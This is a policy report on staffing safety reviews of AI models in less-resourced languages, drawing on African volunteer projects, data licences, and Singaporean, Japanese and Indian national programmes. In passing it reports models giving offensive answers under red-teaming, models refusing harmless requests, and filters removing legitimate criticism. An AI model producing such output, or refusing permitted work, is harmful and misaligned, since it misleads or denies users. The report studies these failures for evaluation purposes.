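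Some newer projects involve professional organisations. AfriMed-QA recruited clinicians across Africa. LINGUA Africa, a 2026 grant programme, supports several projects in health and law. The Masakhane African Languages Hub, an organisation linked to the volunteer community, runs the programme with Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and Google.org. Ten of the 26 projects listed in Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* mention health or medicine in their titles. One is a World Health Organization project in ten languages, including Hausa and Wolof. Another will build clinical language resources in three Ghanaian languages.

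Two projects concern law. The Women Lawyers Association of Malawi will use AI in Chichewa to improve access to justice for women and girls, and SIMAD University in Somalia is developing SomaliLegalLM.

These projects are meant to produce datasets and tools, not panels that review companies' models. Still, an association of lawyers would be a good place to recruit reviewers for legal answers in Chichewa, because it already knows who is qualified and who practises locally. A developer would otherwise have to find this out itself.

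### Unpaid work and credit

*Building Better* (Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad, 2024) surveyed 81 people who work on language technology for less-resourced languages. More than two-thirds had gone without proper credit at least once, whether pay, authorship or other recognition. Some had received company merchandise for months of work. Others said that prominent researchers had taken first authorship on papers to which they had contributed little. The true share could be lower, because people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, but the survey shows that the problem extends beyond one or two projects.

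Singh and colleagues, who organised Aya, write that its contributors were motivated by community, identity and social justice rather than money. The Malagasy coordinator, for example, planned events to build voice apps for people who can't read. The organisers sent gifts to committed volunteers where they could, but couldn't ship them to Somalia or Yemen, and sending one T-shirt to Palestine would have cost an estimated $294.

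Ousidhoum and colleagues object when organisers treat the benefit to a language as sufficient payment, though the volunteers' motives may well be sincere. They recommend paying annotators, under a binding contract if necessary, and agreeing on authorship before work starts. They also suggest telling annotators early that they can become co-authors, for example by analysing errors or explaining culturally specific examples.

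Authorship is easier to share in a smaller project. Nekoto and colleagues' paper names nearly 50 authors from a community of just over 400, or about one in eight. The Aya dataset paper names 33, or about one for every 90 registered users, though many of those users contributed little or nothing.

Unpaid work is easiest to justify when speakers choose the project and want to use the result themselves, and much harder to justify when a company needs a safety check on a commercial product and can afford to pay for it.

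### Who may use the data

Aya's organisers released the dataset under a licence that lets anyone use it, including companies. Some African researchers consider such terms unfair, because a company with large data centres can turn a community's data into a product long before local developers can. The company may then sell the product back to the community.

Chijioke Okorie, Melissa Omino and colleagues designed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) to prevent this. According to CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, people in developing countries can use and change the data freely, but must share it under the same licence and only within developing countries. Users elsewhere owe the African creators royalties or other benefits.

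*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu et al., 2025) presents the Esethu licence, which lets anyone use a dataset for research and lets African organisations use it commercially. Other companies pay a fee, which must fund more data in the same language and fairly paid work for its speakers. The first dataset under the licence contains recordings of eight isiXhosa speakers.

Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand a dataset from 10 hours of speech to 893 in a year and support four full-time transcribers. They assume monthly revenue that starts at 1% of the dataset's original cost and grows by 20% a quarter. At that rate, a year's revenue would be 3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.73%), or about 16% of the original cost. This would buy less than two more hours of speech at the same cost per hour, so the projection must also rely on other assumptions, such as many customers or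 much cheaper recording.

Supporters of open licences worry about restricting access. *Swivuriso* (2025) releases a South African speech dataset under an open Creative Commons licence, while acknowledging that standard licences can undermine community ownership. The Hub, a funder linked to Masakhane, also requires grantees to use open licences, according to the grants website fundsforNGOs. NOODL's designers criticise this kind of licence.

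Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL*, defends the licence as a useful experiment, because giving a researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company the same terms doesn't give them equal opportunities. In April 2026 Tarkowski said it covered a single dataset. At least two datasets now use it: *Mafoko* (2025), a collection of South African terminology, and the Setswana corpus in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026).

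Stricter licences can make more data available. According to Rajab and colleagues, one Namibian project created over 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga but couldn't release them, because there was no suitable African licence that would benefit the people who had made them.

For safety tests, the choice between open and controlled access is less clear. If access requires a fee, a foreign developer might not test in the local language. But controlled access helps keep test questions out of training data, where they would make a model look safer than it is.

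### Grants and paid jobs

The Hub has far more money to distribute than the early volunteers had. LINGUA Africa offers grants of $50,000 to $250,000, plus computing credits, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026). Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for Lingua Africa* (2026) reports that more than 800 applicants from 64 countries competed for the 26 awards. The Hub's 2025 pilot had drawn 93 applications. According to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026), an earlier 2026 call also offered support for studies of how AI performs in real African settings. Such studies are closer to the work that oversight needs.

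Some of this money creates paid work. The Hub employs managers for projects, operations and finance. Its project manager previously ran research programmes at the Masakhane Research Foundation, according to the Hub's website. HausaNLP, a Nigerian research group, won a LINGUA grant to adapt speech technology to the Hausa dialects of Kano, Sokoto, Zaria and Katsina. Such grants can pay people who once volunteered, but there seems to be no published count of how many have found jobs this way, or of how many of those jobs continued after the grant ended.

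Grants also tie the communities to technology companies. Microsoft and Google sell models that need independent review in African languages, so a group that depends on their support might hesitate to publish a damaging result. Marivate suggests other sources of long-term funding, including endowments, international development institutions and a share of revenue from companies that use community data.

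Even the smallest LINGUA grant would cover five reviews at the earlier estimate of $10,000 each. The money would run out after a few model releases, and the reviews would then stop unless developers paid for more.

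## National programs for local-language evaluation

A government can keep paying for reviews after a grant runs out, and it can ask public hospitals and universities to lend reviewers. But governments spend much of their local-language funding on collecting data, such as recordings and translated sentences, or on building national models. They seem to spend less on the people, test questions and grading rules needed to evaluate any company's model and to repeat the evaluation when the model changes.

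Data and models cannot replace that capacity. A national model doesn't protect a Tamil speaker who asks ChatGPT about her child's fever instead. More Tamil text might improve ChatGPT's answer, but somebody still has to check the answer. Olofsson (2026), in *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded*, similarly argues that adding data to training sets is not the same as including communities.

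### Singapore's models and tests

AI Singapore, a national research programme, builds a family of models called SEA-LION and a set of tests called SEA-HELM. Singapore's National Research Foundation funds both. The SEA-LION team is small. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) lists 41 contributors. SEACrowd counts 31 authors for an earlier version, compared with 3,295 contributors to one of Google's Gemini models.

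A small team can do this because it adapts existing models, in this case Nvidia's Nemotron 3, instead of training new ones from scratch. The published training times and processor counts imply roughly 13,000 processor-hours for two model sizes. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, the computing would cost about $40,000, the same as four of the 300-answer reviews estimated earlier. Salaries, data and failed experiments would add much more.

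SEA-HELM covered five languages in 2025: Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025) lists 27 tests, of which 16 use text originally written in the language, ten use human translations and one uses machine translation. Linguists and native speakers wrote the Indonesian and Tamil grammar tests, and Filipino speakers helped write 150 prompts about everyday situations. The paid native speakers who translated and checked material were mostly students and members of the public rather than local experts.

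The 2026 version adds Malay and Burmese and averages each model's scores over eight runs. Scores range from 0, which is no better than guessing, to 100. The table compares Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter model with AI Singapore's adaptation of it.

| Language | Overall: Nvidia | Overall: SEA-LION | Safety: Nvidia | Safety: SEA-LION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Filipino | 66.9 | 71.0 | 45.2 | 41.9 |
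| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 | 55.2 | 49.3 |
| Malay | 68.7 | 73.3 | 21.4 | 34.7 |
| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 | 0.0 | 65.6 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 | 30.4 | 32.3 |
| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 | 47.4 | 47.5 |

The adapted model scores higher overall in every language, but its safety scores fell in Filipino and Indonesian. A developer who looked only at the overall score would miss this. The scores were published without error ranges, so some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. The safety score also mainly measures whether a model can recognise harmful text, not whether its own answers are safe. Susanto and colleagues warned that even a high safety score on the 2025 version would not guarantee a safe model.

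Much of the local safety material comes from a newer test, *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025). People from seven countries chose 1,338 local topics and wrote safe and unsafe prompts about them. The full test has 21,640 items, but most are translations, English versions or model-written answers. Native speakers wrote 3,010 prompts in a Southeast Asian language, about 14% of all items.

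Tasawong and colleagues used the test to measure how well 20 safety filters and general models tell harmful text from harmless text. On average, the systems scored 5 to 6 points lower on a 100-point scale in Southeast Asian languages than in English, and they did worst in Tamil and Burmese. *SEA-Guard* (2026) applies the same test to commercial filters from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Singapore can therefore check foreign companies' systems as well as its own.

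None of SEA-HELM's eight categories is devoted to medical or legal advice. AI Singapore also uses SEA-HELM to grade its own SEA-LION models, and eight of the SEA-HELM paper's ten authors are among the 41 SEA-LION contributors. The grading may still be fair, and the scores are public. But people who build both a model and its test tend to test for problems they already know about, so another group should write some of the questions.

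### Singapore's red-teaming challenge

Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. In late 2024, Singapore's IMDA, the government agency planning the test of Singapore law, ran a red-teaming challenge with the American nonprofit Humane Intelligence. Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that over 350 people from nine Asian countries tested four language models for stereotypes, in English and regional languages. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) calls the challenge one of the largest public red-teaming exercises outsiders have run on commercial-grade models.

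IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* recommends consulting local people on where to draw the line between harmful and acceptable answers. The challenge's organisers first held workshops where participants from each country named their three main concerns about bias. They also used participants' feedback when analysing answers in regional languages.

The challenge opened on 5 November 2024 with an in-person event for experts in culture, language and AI, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*. Japan sent six people from two universities, a national research centre, its AI safety institute and an industry association (University of Tokyo, 2024). If the other countries sent similar numbers, about 54 people attended in person and most of the 350 participants took part online.

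The models gave offensive answers in English and all eight Asian languages tested, according to a newspaper report carried by Magzter. Participants were trying to provoke such answers, so the result doesn't show how common they are.

A challenge like this is a quick way to find native speakers who can recognise a stereotype, but it doesn't by itself create a lasting panel. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports just over 80 participants in the latest edition, compared with 39 in 2024. They came from 14 countries, or about six people per country. The topic also changed from stereotypes to leaks of private data, so comparing the two editions can't show whether models have become less biased.

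### Japan's AnswerCarefully

Japan used a smaller group over a longer period. AnswerCarefully is a set of 1,800 Japanese questions that a model should answer with care, each with a reference answer (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, *AnswerCarefully*, 2025). It comes from LLM-jp, a multi-organisation project to build open Japanese models, centred at the National Institute of Informatics. Project members and contracted annotators wrote the first 945 questions by hand (*LLM-jp*, 2024).

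The writers had no instructions to include Japanese culture, but 27% of the questions contained something specific to it. A translated English test would probably have missed many of these.

In August 2024, three people graded the answers of 12 models to 183 of the questions. On their five-point scale, 1 and 2 meant a safety violation, 3 meant safe but useless, and 4 and 5 meant acceptable, so a model that refused everything couldn't get a good grade. If two grades differed by two points or more, or only one of them marked a safety violation, the person who wrote the guidelines decided. The models' results varied greatly, even though the questions contained no tricks.

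This took 6,588 grades, or about 550 hours of work at five minutes each. A national institute can organise that, but a volunteer group would struggle to repeat it for every new model.

The reference answers raised the correlation between GPT-4's grades and the average of the three people's grades from 0.51 to 0.67, about as high as between any two of the people. By the formula for combining human and machine grades, 100 human grades combined with GPT-4's could be as informative as at most about 180 human grades alone, up from about 134 without the reference answers. Experts have to write each reference answer only once, although someone must update it when the law or medical advice changes.

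The team also added the questions to the training data for a Japanese model, which reduced the share of its answers with a safety violation from 44.5% to 15.3%, as graded by GPT-4.

The full test portion has only six questions for each of 56 kinds of harm. If a model answers all six safely, its failure rate on similar questions could be as high as 39%, with 95% confidence (because 0.61^6 is about 0.05). The test can therefore reveal a bad model but is too small to show that a model is safe on a particular subject.

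The project has kept the dataset in use. A later version adds English translations and notes on which questions depend on Japanese culture, so that other countries can adapt the questions. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer Japanese model, cites a 2026 conference paper about the dataset.

### India's Bhashini and its safety institute

India's government launched Bhashini in 2022 to provide translation, speech recognition and speech synthesis that any public body can add to its website or app. The Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence for Culture and Languages* (2026) says Bhashini handles speech in 22 languages and text in 36. *AI Language Assamese and Other Languages* (2026), the Ministry of Education's reply to a member of parliament, adds that over 70 research institutes helped develop Bhashini's models and that its data include 246 million pairs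 of translated sentences. The reply gives no figure for spending.

Members of the public contribute some of the data through a programme called Bhasha Daan, or "language donation". Construction World's *Bhashini Samudaye Onboards Over 10,000 Contributors* reports that more than 10,000 people have signed up to create and label data. That is over three times as many as registered for Aya, though the number of sign-ups doesn't measure how much each person did. These people could also judge a model's answers, but their published tasks mostly involve producing data.

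Bhashini is already in wide use. Vajiram & Ravi's *Digital India BHASHINI Division* reports that it runs more than 15 million inferences a day (an inference is one run of a model, such as translating a passage). IANS's *Govt launches AI-enabled document translation solution* (2026) describes a new service for translating the reports of India's national auditor. IANS's *BHASHINI showcases multilingual AI healthcare solutions* (2026) reports that doctors at one institute use Bhashini to dictate clinical histories and discharge instructions, and that another institute uses it to help doctors talk to patients who speak a different language.

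At this scale, even rare errors affect many people. If reviewers found no serious errors in a random 3,000 outputs, up to 0.1% of all outputs could still contain one, which would be 15,000 a day.

The IndiaAI Safety Institute is the body best placed to organise such checks. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser describes it as a central hub that works with universities and companies on research that uses Indian data and suits India's languages and cultures. In March 2026, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) said that the institute's tools and frameworks were still in development. There seem to be no published figures for its staff or spending, and no published results from tests of models in Indian languages.

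India was also not listed as a participant in the governments' joint test in ten languages, although one of the languages was Telugu, which has over 80 million speakers, nearly all of them in India.

India's AI summit in February 2026 encouraged companies to take part in multilingual evaluation, as ISAS's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* notes. Without its own reviewers, though, India would have to rely on the companies' account of the results.

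### National models and the people who can check them

Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani and Socket launched four models with state support at the same summit, according to Tech Observer. BharatGen, a consortium of public institutes led by IIT Bombay, aims to cover all 22 languages listed in India's constitution. ThePrint's *India's AI ambitions hinge on closing the country's vast language divide* (2026) reported in June that AI models still have difficulty with many Indian languages. Governments elsewhere have similar projects. Chile's national AI centre leads Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, and South Korea has backed several competing teams.

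Switzerland's Apertus shows how a national model can support a very small language. Two federal universities built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which provided the computing. The acknowledgements in *Apertus* (2025) thank everyone at Lia Rumantscha, the organisation that promotes Romansh. Romansh is a national language with about 60,000 speakers, so a company would have little commercial reason to work with the organisation.

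But training a model to write Romansh doesn't increase the number of doctors who can check its answers. Switzerland has about 40,000 doctors, and roughly 270 of them speak Romansh if they do so at the same rate as other residents. If 80% of those have current local practice and 2% of that group are available, as assumed earlier, only about four could review medical answers. If the government persuaded hospitals to release doctors for a few hours a month and this raised availability to 10%, about 21 could. This would probably help oversight more than another version of the model, although the stakes are lower than for Hausa because nearly all Romansh speakers can also ask in German.

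### What a government can add

A national program can keep the same people working on the same tests for years, which would be hard for a group that depends on one-year grants. SEA-HELM began in 2023 under another name, and several of the same people still work on it. They have added languages, replaced single runs with repeated ones and built a new safety test.

A government can also reach professionals more easily than a foreign company can, because public hospitals employ them and licensing bodies register them. Bhashini's partners already include two of India's leading medical institutes and the army's medical service. Their doctors could check medical answers in the languages their patients speak, and the hospitals could count the hours as paid work.

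The cost would be modest. By the earlier estimate, reviewing one field in one language for 20 model releases a year takes 2,000 hours. Reviewing medicine in India's 22 constitutional languages would take 44,000 hours a year, which would cost $4.4 million at $100 an hour and much less at Indian salaries. By comparison, India has approved ₹482.85 crore (roughly $50 million) to digitise old manuscripts between 2024 and 2031, or about $7 million a year.

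National bodies may also have more right to decide what counts as harmful, such as which remarks about an ethnic or religious group in Indonesia are insults. A company in California has a weak claim to make that decision alone, and the workshops before Singapore's challenge let people from each country make it. Their choices weren't democratic, since the organisers picked the participants, but they can be defended to the people they affect.

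### Duplication, missing languages and state control

Separate national programmes can waste money by repeating the same work. Carnegie Endowment's *Speaking in Code* (2025) describes three families of models for all of Southeast Asia (SEA-LION, SeaLLM and Sailor) and others for Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam. Much of this effort goes into training similar models on the same languages.

The objection is weaker for tests. Two teams that write Thai safety questions independently will notice different problems, and a developer can't train a model to pass a test it hasn't seen. Countries could still share what doesn't depend on place, such as grading software and questions about poisons. Japan's notes on which questions are culturally specific make this sharing easier.

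Neglect of minority languages is harder to fix because national programmes tend to choose languages by official status rather than need. SEA-HELM covers seven languages, all official somewhere in the region. It omits Javanese, which has far more native speakers than several of the seven, as well as Khmer and Lao.

The Indian ministry was replying to a question specifically about Bishnupriya Manipuri, a small language of north-eastern India. Its reply lists datasets for Assamese and mentions support for Bengali, but it does not mention Bishnupriya Manipuri. India has a separate translation platform for tribal languages, including Bhili, Mundari and Gondi, but that platform also provides a service rather than evaluation.

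When a language is spoken in several countries, test questions written for one may not suit the others. In SEA-SafeguardBench, the Tamil questions represent Singapore, although most Tamil speakers live in India and Sri Lanka. A filter that does well on them may catch what offends people in Singapore but miss an insult about caste in Tamil Nadu or about the civil war in Sri Lanka. India's programs also cover Tamil, so Singapore and India could each write questions for their own speakers and publish separate scores. There is no obvious organization to do this for Rohingya, whose speakers are mostly refugees or stateless.

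The most serious risk is that a government will use a safety test to suppress criticism. SEA-SafeguardBench shows how easily the two can become mixed. Its guidelines require text to be appropriate to a country's "tradition and regulation", so national law helps define harm. For one part of the test, four people labelled each prompt and answer. They disagreed more about local topics than about general ones, and some considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe while others did not. (Insulting the royal family is a crime in Thailand, but Tasawong and colleagues note that criticism is not.)

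Tasawong and colleagues labeled items without a clear majority "sensitive". Because the filters can only answer "safe" or "harmful", the team scored sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive answers as harmful, which removes the disagreement from the scores. A filter therefore gets credit for blocking a disputed answer about the royal family. The team chose this rule out of caution, with no sign of pressure from any government, and also published results without the sensitive items.

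A less scrupulous agency could tell its reviewers to mark all such criticism as harmful, and the published score would look like any other safety score. AnswerCarefully offers some protection against this because its writers followed principles agreed by the G7 countries, including human rights and democracy, and tried to present several viewpoints on sensitive subjects. Other programmes could score illegal content separately from dangerous content and publish each reviewer's label. A developer could then follow Thai law in Thailand without teaching its model that criticism of a king is dangerous everywhere.

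## What developers and regulators can know when review is thin

A safety score depends on the reviewers as well as on the model. Reviewers miss some bad answers and reject some good ones, so the failure rate they report differs from the true one. A regulator who sees only the score can't tell how large the difference is.

### How reviewers' mistakes distort a failure rate

Two numbers describe a reviewer's accuracy. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of bad answers the reviewer catches, and specificity (Sp) is the share of good answers the reviewer passes. If *p* is the true share of bad answers, then

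observed failure rate = *p* × Se + (1 − *p*) × (1 − Sp)

The first term counts the bad answers that the reviewer catches, and the second counts the good answers that the reviewer wrongly rejects.

Real measurements are hard to find, so suppose for illustration that a Hausa-speaking doctor has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, while a bilingual generalist has 0.50 and 0.95.

| True failure rate | Doctor reports | Generalist reports |
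|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 2.8% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 18.8% | 14.0% |

When the true rate rises from 2% to 10%, the doctor's figure rises from 2.8% to 9.9%, but the generalist's rises only from 5.9% to 9.5%. A developer that relied on the generalist would see a modest increase even though the true rate had risen fivefold.

When 10% of answers are bad, the generalist's figure is close to the truth only because his two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 of them bad, he catches 50 bad answers, misses the other 50 and rejects 45 good ones. If the developer trained the model on his verdicts, almost half of the answers labelled "bad" in the training data would be good.

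Rearranging the formula gives a correction, which epidemiologists also use when a medical test makes mistakes:

*p* = (observed rate − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the generalist's 5.9%, the correction gives (0.059 − 0.05) / 0.45, or 2%, the true rate. But it requires Se and Sp, which only experts can establish, because measuring them requires knowing which answers are bad.

The result is also sensitive to small errors in the generalist's specificity. If it were 0.96 instead of 0.95, the same 5.9% would imply a true rate of 4.1%. If it were 0.94, the implied rate would be slightly below zero. To estimate his specificity to within one percentage point, a developer would have to test him on about 1,800 answers that an expert had confirmed as good. At ten minutes each, that is 300 hours of expert work. The developer would no longer need the generalist's failure rate by then, because the expert's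 reviews would already have provided one.

The effort could still be worthwhile if the developer reused the same Se and Sp for later models, but this is risky because each model makes different mistakes. Suppose half of a model's bad answers are garbled Hausa, of which the generalist catches 90%, and half are fluent answers with a wrong dose, of which he catches 10%. His overall sensitivity is 0.50. A new model never garbles its Hausa but gives just as many wrong doses, so the true failure rate falls from 10% to 5%. The generalist now flags 5.25% of answers, and correcting this with his old sensitivity gives an estimated failure rate of about 0.6%. The developer would think the model was nearly safe when 5% of its answers had a wrong dose.

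Even if sensitivity and specificity were known exactly, the generalist's verdicts would give a less precise estimate than the doctor's. For a true rate of 2% and a sample of 300 answers, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about two percentage points with the doctor and six with the generalist. The generalist would have to grade about 2,400 answers to match the precision the doctor achieves with 300.

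### What developers publish about language

A system card is a developer's report on a model and its pre-release tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, includes a short warning that output quality varies by language. It also reports that the model averaged 94.0% on Global MMLU, the translated exam questions described earlier, across 42 languages that include Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. The model averaged 93.0% on MILU, a test of culturally specific knowledge in ten Indian languages and English.

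These high scores are good evidence that the model understands many languages, but an average over 42 languages can be high even if the model fails badly in one. A model that scored 95% in 41 languages and 53% in the last would also average 94.0%. The previous model, Fable 5, averaged 93.6%, and the improvement of 0.4 points could come from a small gain in every language or a gain of about 17 points in just one.

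Both tests also measure knowledge rather than safety. A model can correctly identify the disease in a Yoruba exam question, yet its advice could still lead a Yoruba-speaking mother to wait too long before going to hospital. Anthropic tested health answers separately, and Fable 5.1 scored 66.7% on HealthBench, or 60% after a penalty for long answers. These are again overall scores, and another Claude model graded the answers, which may have biased the grading in Fable 5.1's favour.

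Anthropic hires workers through data platforms to compare answers, check safety and try to make its models misbehave. Its description of these workers covers their pay and working conditions but not their languages or professions, so a regulator can't tell from it whether anyone qualified reviewed the models' medical answers in Yoruba, for example.

Test results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor on 9 November, ten weeks after the earlier card. Three reviewers each working five hours a week would need almost seven weeks to do the 100 hours of work estimated earlier for one language and one profession, so their results would describe the latest model for about three weeks.

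OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* compares the new model with its predecessor on difficult requests from real use and from people trying to provoke bad answers. The new model responded more safely and refused fewer harmless requests. Requests from real use are more realistic than exam questions, but languages that appear rarely may hardly affect the overall result. If Hausa made up 0.1% of such a sample and the failure rate in Hausa doubled from 10% to 20%, the overall failure rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points.

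Six days after OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it expanded its description of the limitations of its alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as intended. It explained that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The same reasoning applies to languages in which nobody has tested the model.

Developers have sometimes worked with speakers of smaller languages. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI and outside researchers developed tests in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba with the help of "language facilitators". The model did better than earlier ones at reading comprehension and reasoning in these languages, and the gap with English narrowed. This showed that a large company can organise such work, but a model that understands a language well may still give unsafe advice in it.

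It can be hard to find out even which languages a developer has tried to support. Peppin and colleagues reported in 2025 that listing supported languages was not standard practice. "Supported" is also ambiguous, because web text contains many languages that a developer never chose. For example, the French company Mistral claimed to support only a handful of languages, but people used its models in many others. Peppin and colleagues argue that developers should instead disclose how much deliberate work and testing each language received.

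Outside research fills only part of the gap, because it also focuses mostly on English. In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) reviewed 207 safety studies and found that 189 covered only or mainly English. They searched only for publications in English, so they may have missed work published in other languages.

Existing tests are also rarely specific to a profession. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from four policy organisations, cites a Microsoft Research survey which found that only one test covers many of the languages with millions of speakers. The paper adds that a health test translated from English into an Indian language might leave out tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West.

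### What the industry's own advice recommends

Some of the most detailed advice comes from industry. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on the safety of advanced AI, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* in 2026. The paper covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and serious cyberattacks. It doesn't cover medicine or law, but many of its recommendations apply to them too.

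According to the brief, people who design and grade tests in a language should combine native fluency with expertise in the relevant risk. This is close to the definition of a local expert, though the wording would also allow a native speaker to work with a distant specialist, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

The pool of experts for these subjects is even smaller than for medicine because the test questions themselves can be dangerous. Export-control laws may limit who can see them in another country, and every translator or annotation platform that handles them could leak them. The supply formula therefore needs a fifth share, the proportion of experts who can get permission to see the material. If only one in five can, a pool of ten experts shrinks to two. A question about a malaria dose doesn't need this secrecy, so medical reviewers should be easier to organise.

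Since nobody can test 7,000 languages thoroughly, the Forum suggests three tiers:

- Languages in the top tier would get full testing. Developers would choose them by number of speakers, the presence of dangerous groups, the variety of language families and scripts, and available resources.
- A second group would get basic testing.
- Low-resource languages would get a minimum level of safety and some investment in research.

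The Forum doesn't define the minimum level or say how many languages belong in each tier. Using available resources as a criterion is practical, but it could direct the most testing to languages that already have the most reviewers and leave the languages with the largest gaps in the bottom tier.

Attacks are an exception because an attacker can choose any language, including one the attacker doesn't speak, so the Forum recommends testing models for resistance to attacks in more languages. A weakness in Tajik could endanger people everywhere. Companies may have less reason to look for a wrong malaria dose in Tajik, which would mainly endanger Tajik speakers. For medicine, it would be fairer to set priorities by counting the people likely to rely on the model because they have no doctor nearby.

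The Forum also wants tests to measure how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, a baseline that differs between languages. An answer on the first page of an English web search might be impossible to find in Hausa, so a model that gives this answer could help a Hausa speaker more than an English speaker, whether the purpose is harmful or good. Measuring this requires a separate baseline for each language, including what a web search in that language returns.

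The brief recommends reporting results by language (and dialect or script where relevant), type of harm and method of questioning, and showing how much reviewers disagreed. It warns against a single overall score and recommends checking model judges separately in each language and culture. Developers should also test the model and the finished product separately, because a chatbot often has filters around the model. A bad answer in Hausa could mean that the model is unsafe, that the filter can't process Hausa, or both, and the two problems need different fixes.

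Some of this advice applies to the scores that the Forum's own founders publish. The brief notes that if a model's training data included an English test, translations of that test may be compromised too. Global MMLU derives from an English test that has been public since 2020, so its scores may overstate how well models answer new questions.

National AI safety institutes have a large role in the Forum's plan. They can bring together local experts and provide secure computers for dangerous material. The Forum wants sensitive test questions to stay private, which makes outside checks harder, so it proposes standard disclosures of a test's methods, cultural assumptions and overall results.

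### Promises and legal duties

Several of the same companies had already promised to improve multilingual testing in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced at the country's AI summit on 19 February 2026. The signatories include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, as well as the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI, according to Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*.

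The two New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments are to improve understanding of how people use AI, so that governments can make better policy on matters such as jobs (Rediff's *AI Impact Commitments in New Delhi*), and to strengthen testing across languages, cultures and uses. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* adds that signatories will work with governments and local organisations on datasets, tests and expertise for under-represented languages.

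"Expertise" is the word in the promise most relevant to the supply of reviewers, but the promise as reported is broad. A company could claim to have kept it by running a multiple-choice test in 42 languages, or by paying doctors in Kano to review answers in Hausa. Only the doctors' reviews would give a regulator much information about medical advice in Hausa.

The commitments are also voluntary, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) notes. Bhatia and colleagues welcome them but worry that companies could treat them as a formality. They want evaluators independent of the companies, protection from legal threats for researchers who test models in good faith, and regular publication of detailed results. Some companies already give researchers special access, but the companies choose who gets it.

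Bhatia and colleagues also describe what local experts can add before grading starts. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, worked with India's community health workers on a set of tests called Samiksha. The workers explained which terms people use and how long they want answers to be. Reviewers who joined only after the tests were finished would have had less chance to correct the wording or the expected answer length.

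The Forum's July brief, one follow-up to the New Delhi summit, cites the commitments and gives companies practical advice but no test results. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum* reports that the next summit in the series is in Geneva in 2027. That summit would be a natural deadline for signatories to publish scores by language.

Binding rules seem to contain little about language. Peppin and colleagues found in 2025 that it did not feature prominently in the EU's AI Act, the drafting of the EU's code of practice for powerful models, or the safety commitments that 16 companies signed in Seoul. Anthropic lists the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act among the rules it follows. Both focus on very severe risks, such as AI helping someone build a weapon, so they probably wouldn't cover a wrong malaria dose given in Hausa.

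Some laws push companies to use automated systems before anyone has checked them in the local language. Lucas and colleagues count at least 22 countries that require automated moderation of online content. If the filters work badly in a language, they can miss threats and remove legitimate criticism. A government that wants to suppress criticism may have little interest in fixing them.

A regulator could ask developers for much better information with little extra effort. For example, a developer might report that two doctors practising in Nigeria had reviewed 300 Hausa medical answers and rejected six. If the answers were a random sample and the doctors made no mistakes, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would be about 0.7% to 4.3%. The developer could also report how often the doctors disagreed and how many deliberately planted errors each had caught, which would show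 how far to trust their reviews. If nobody qualified had read the answers, the developer could report that too.

### Choices when no reviewer is available

A developer with no one qualified to review medical answers in Hausa still has to decide what to do when someone asks a medical question in Hausa. It can answer with a warning, restrict the most dangerous topics, answer in English, or wait until it has qualified reviewers.

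The right choice depends partly on where people would otherwise get advice. In the earlier example, a generalist's review of 300 answers put the true failure rate between 0% and 8%. If a user's only alternative is a market trader whose advice is dangerous 15% of the time, even this rough estimate is enough to favour the model, provided its mistakes are no more serious than the trader's. If the alternative is a nurse whose advice is dangerous 4% of the time, the model could be better or worse, and only a more accurate review would show which.

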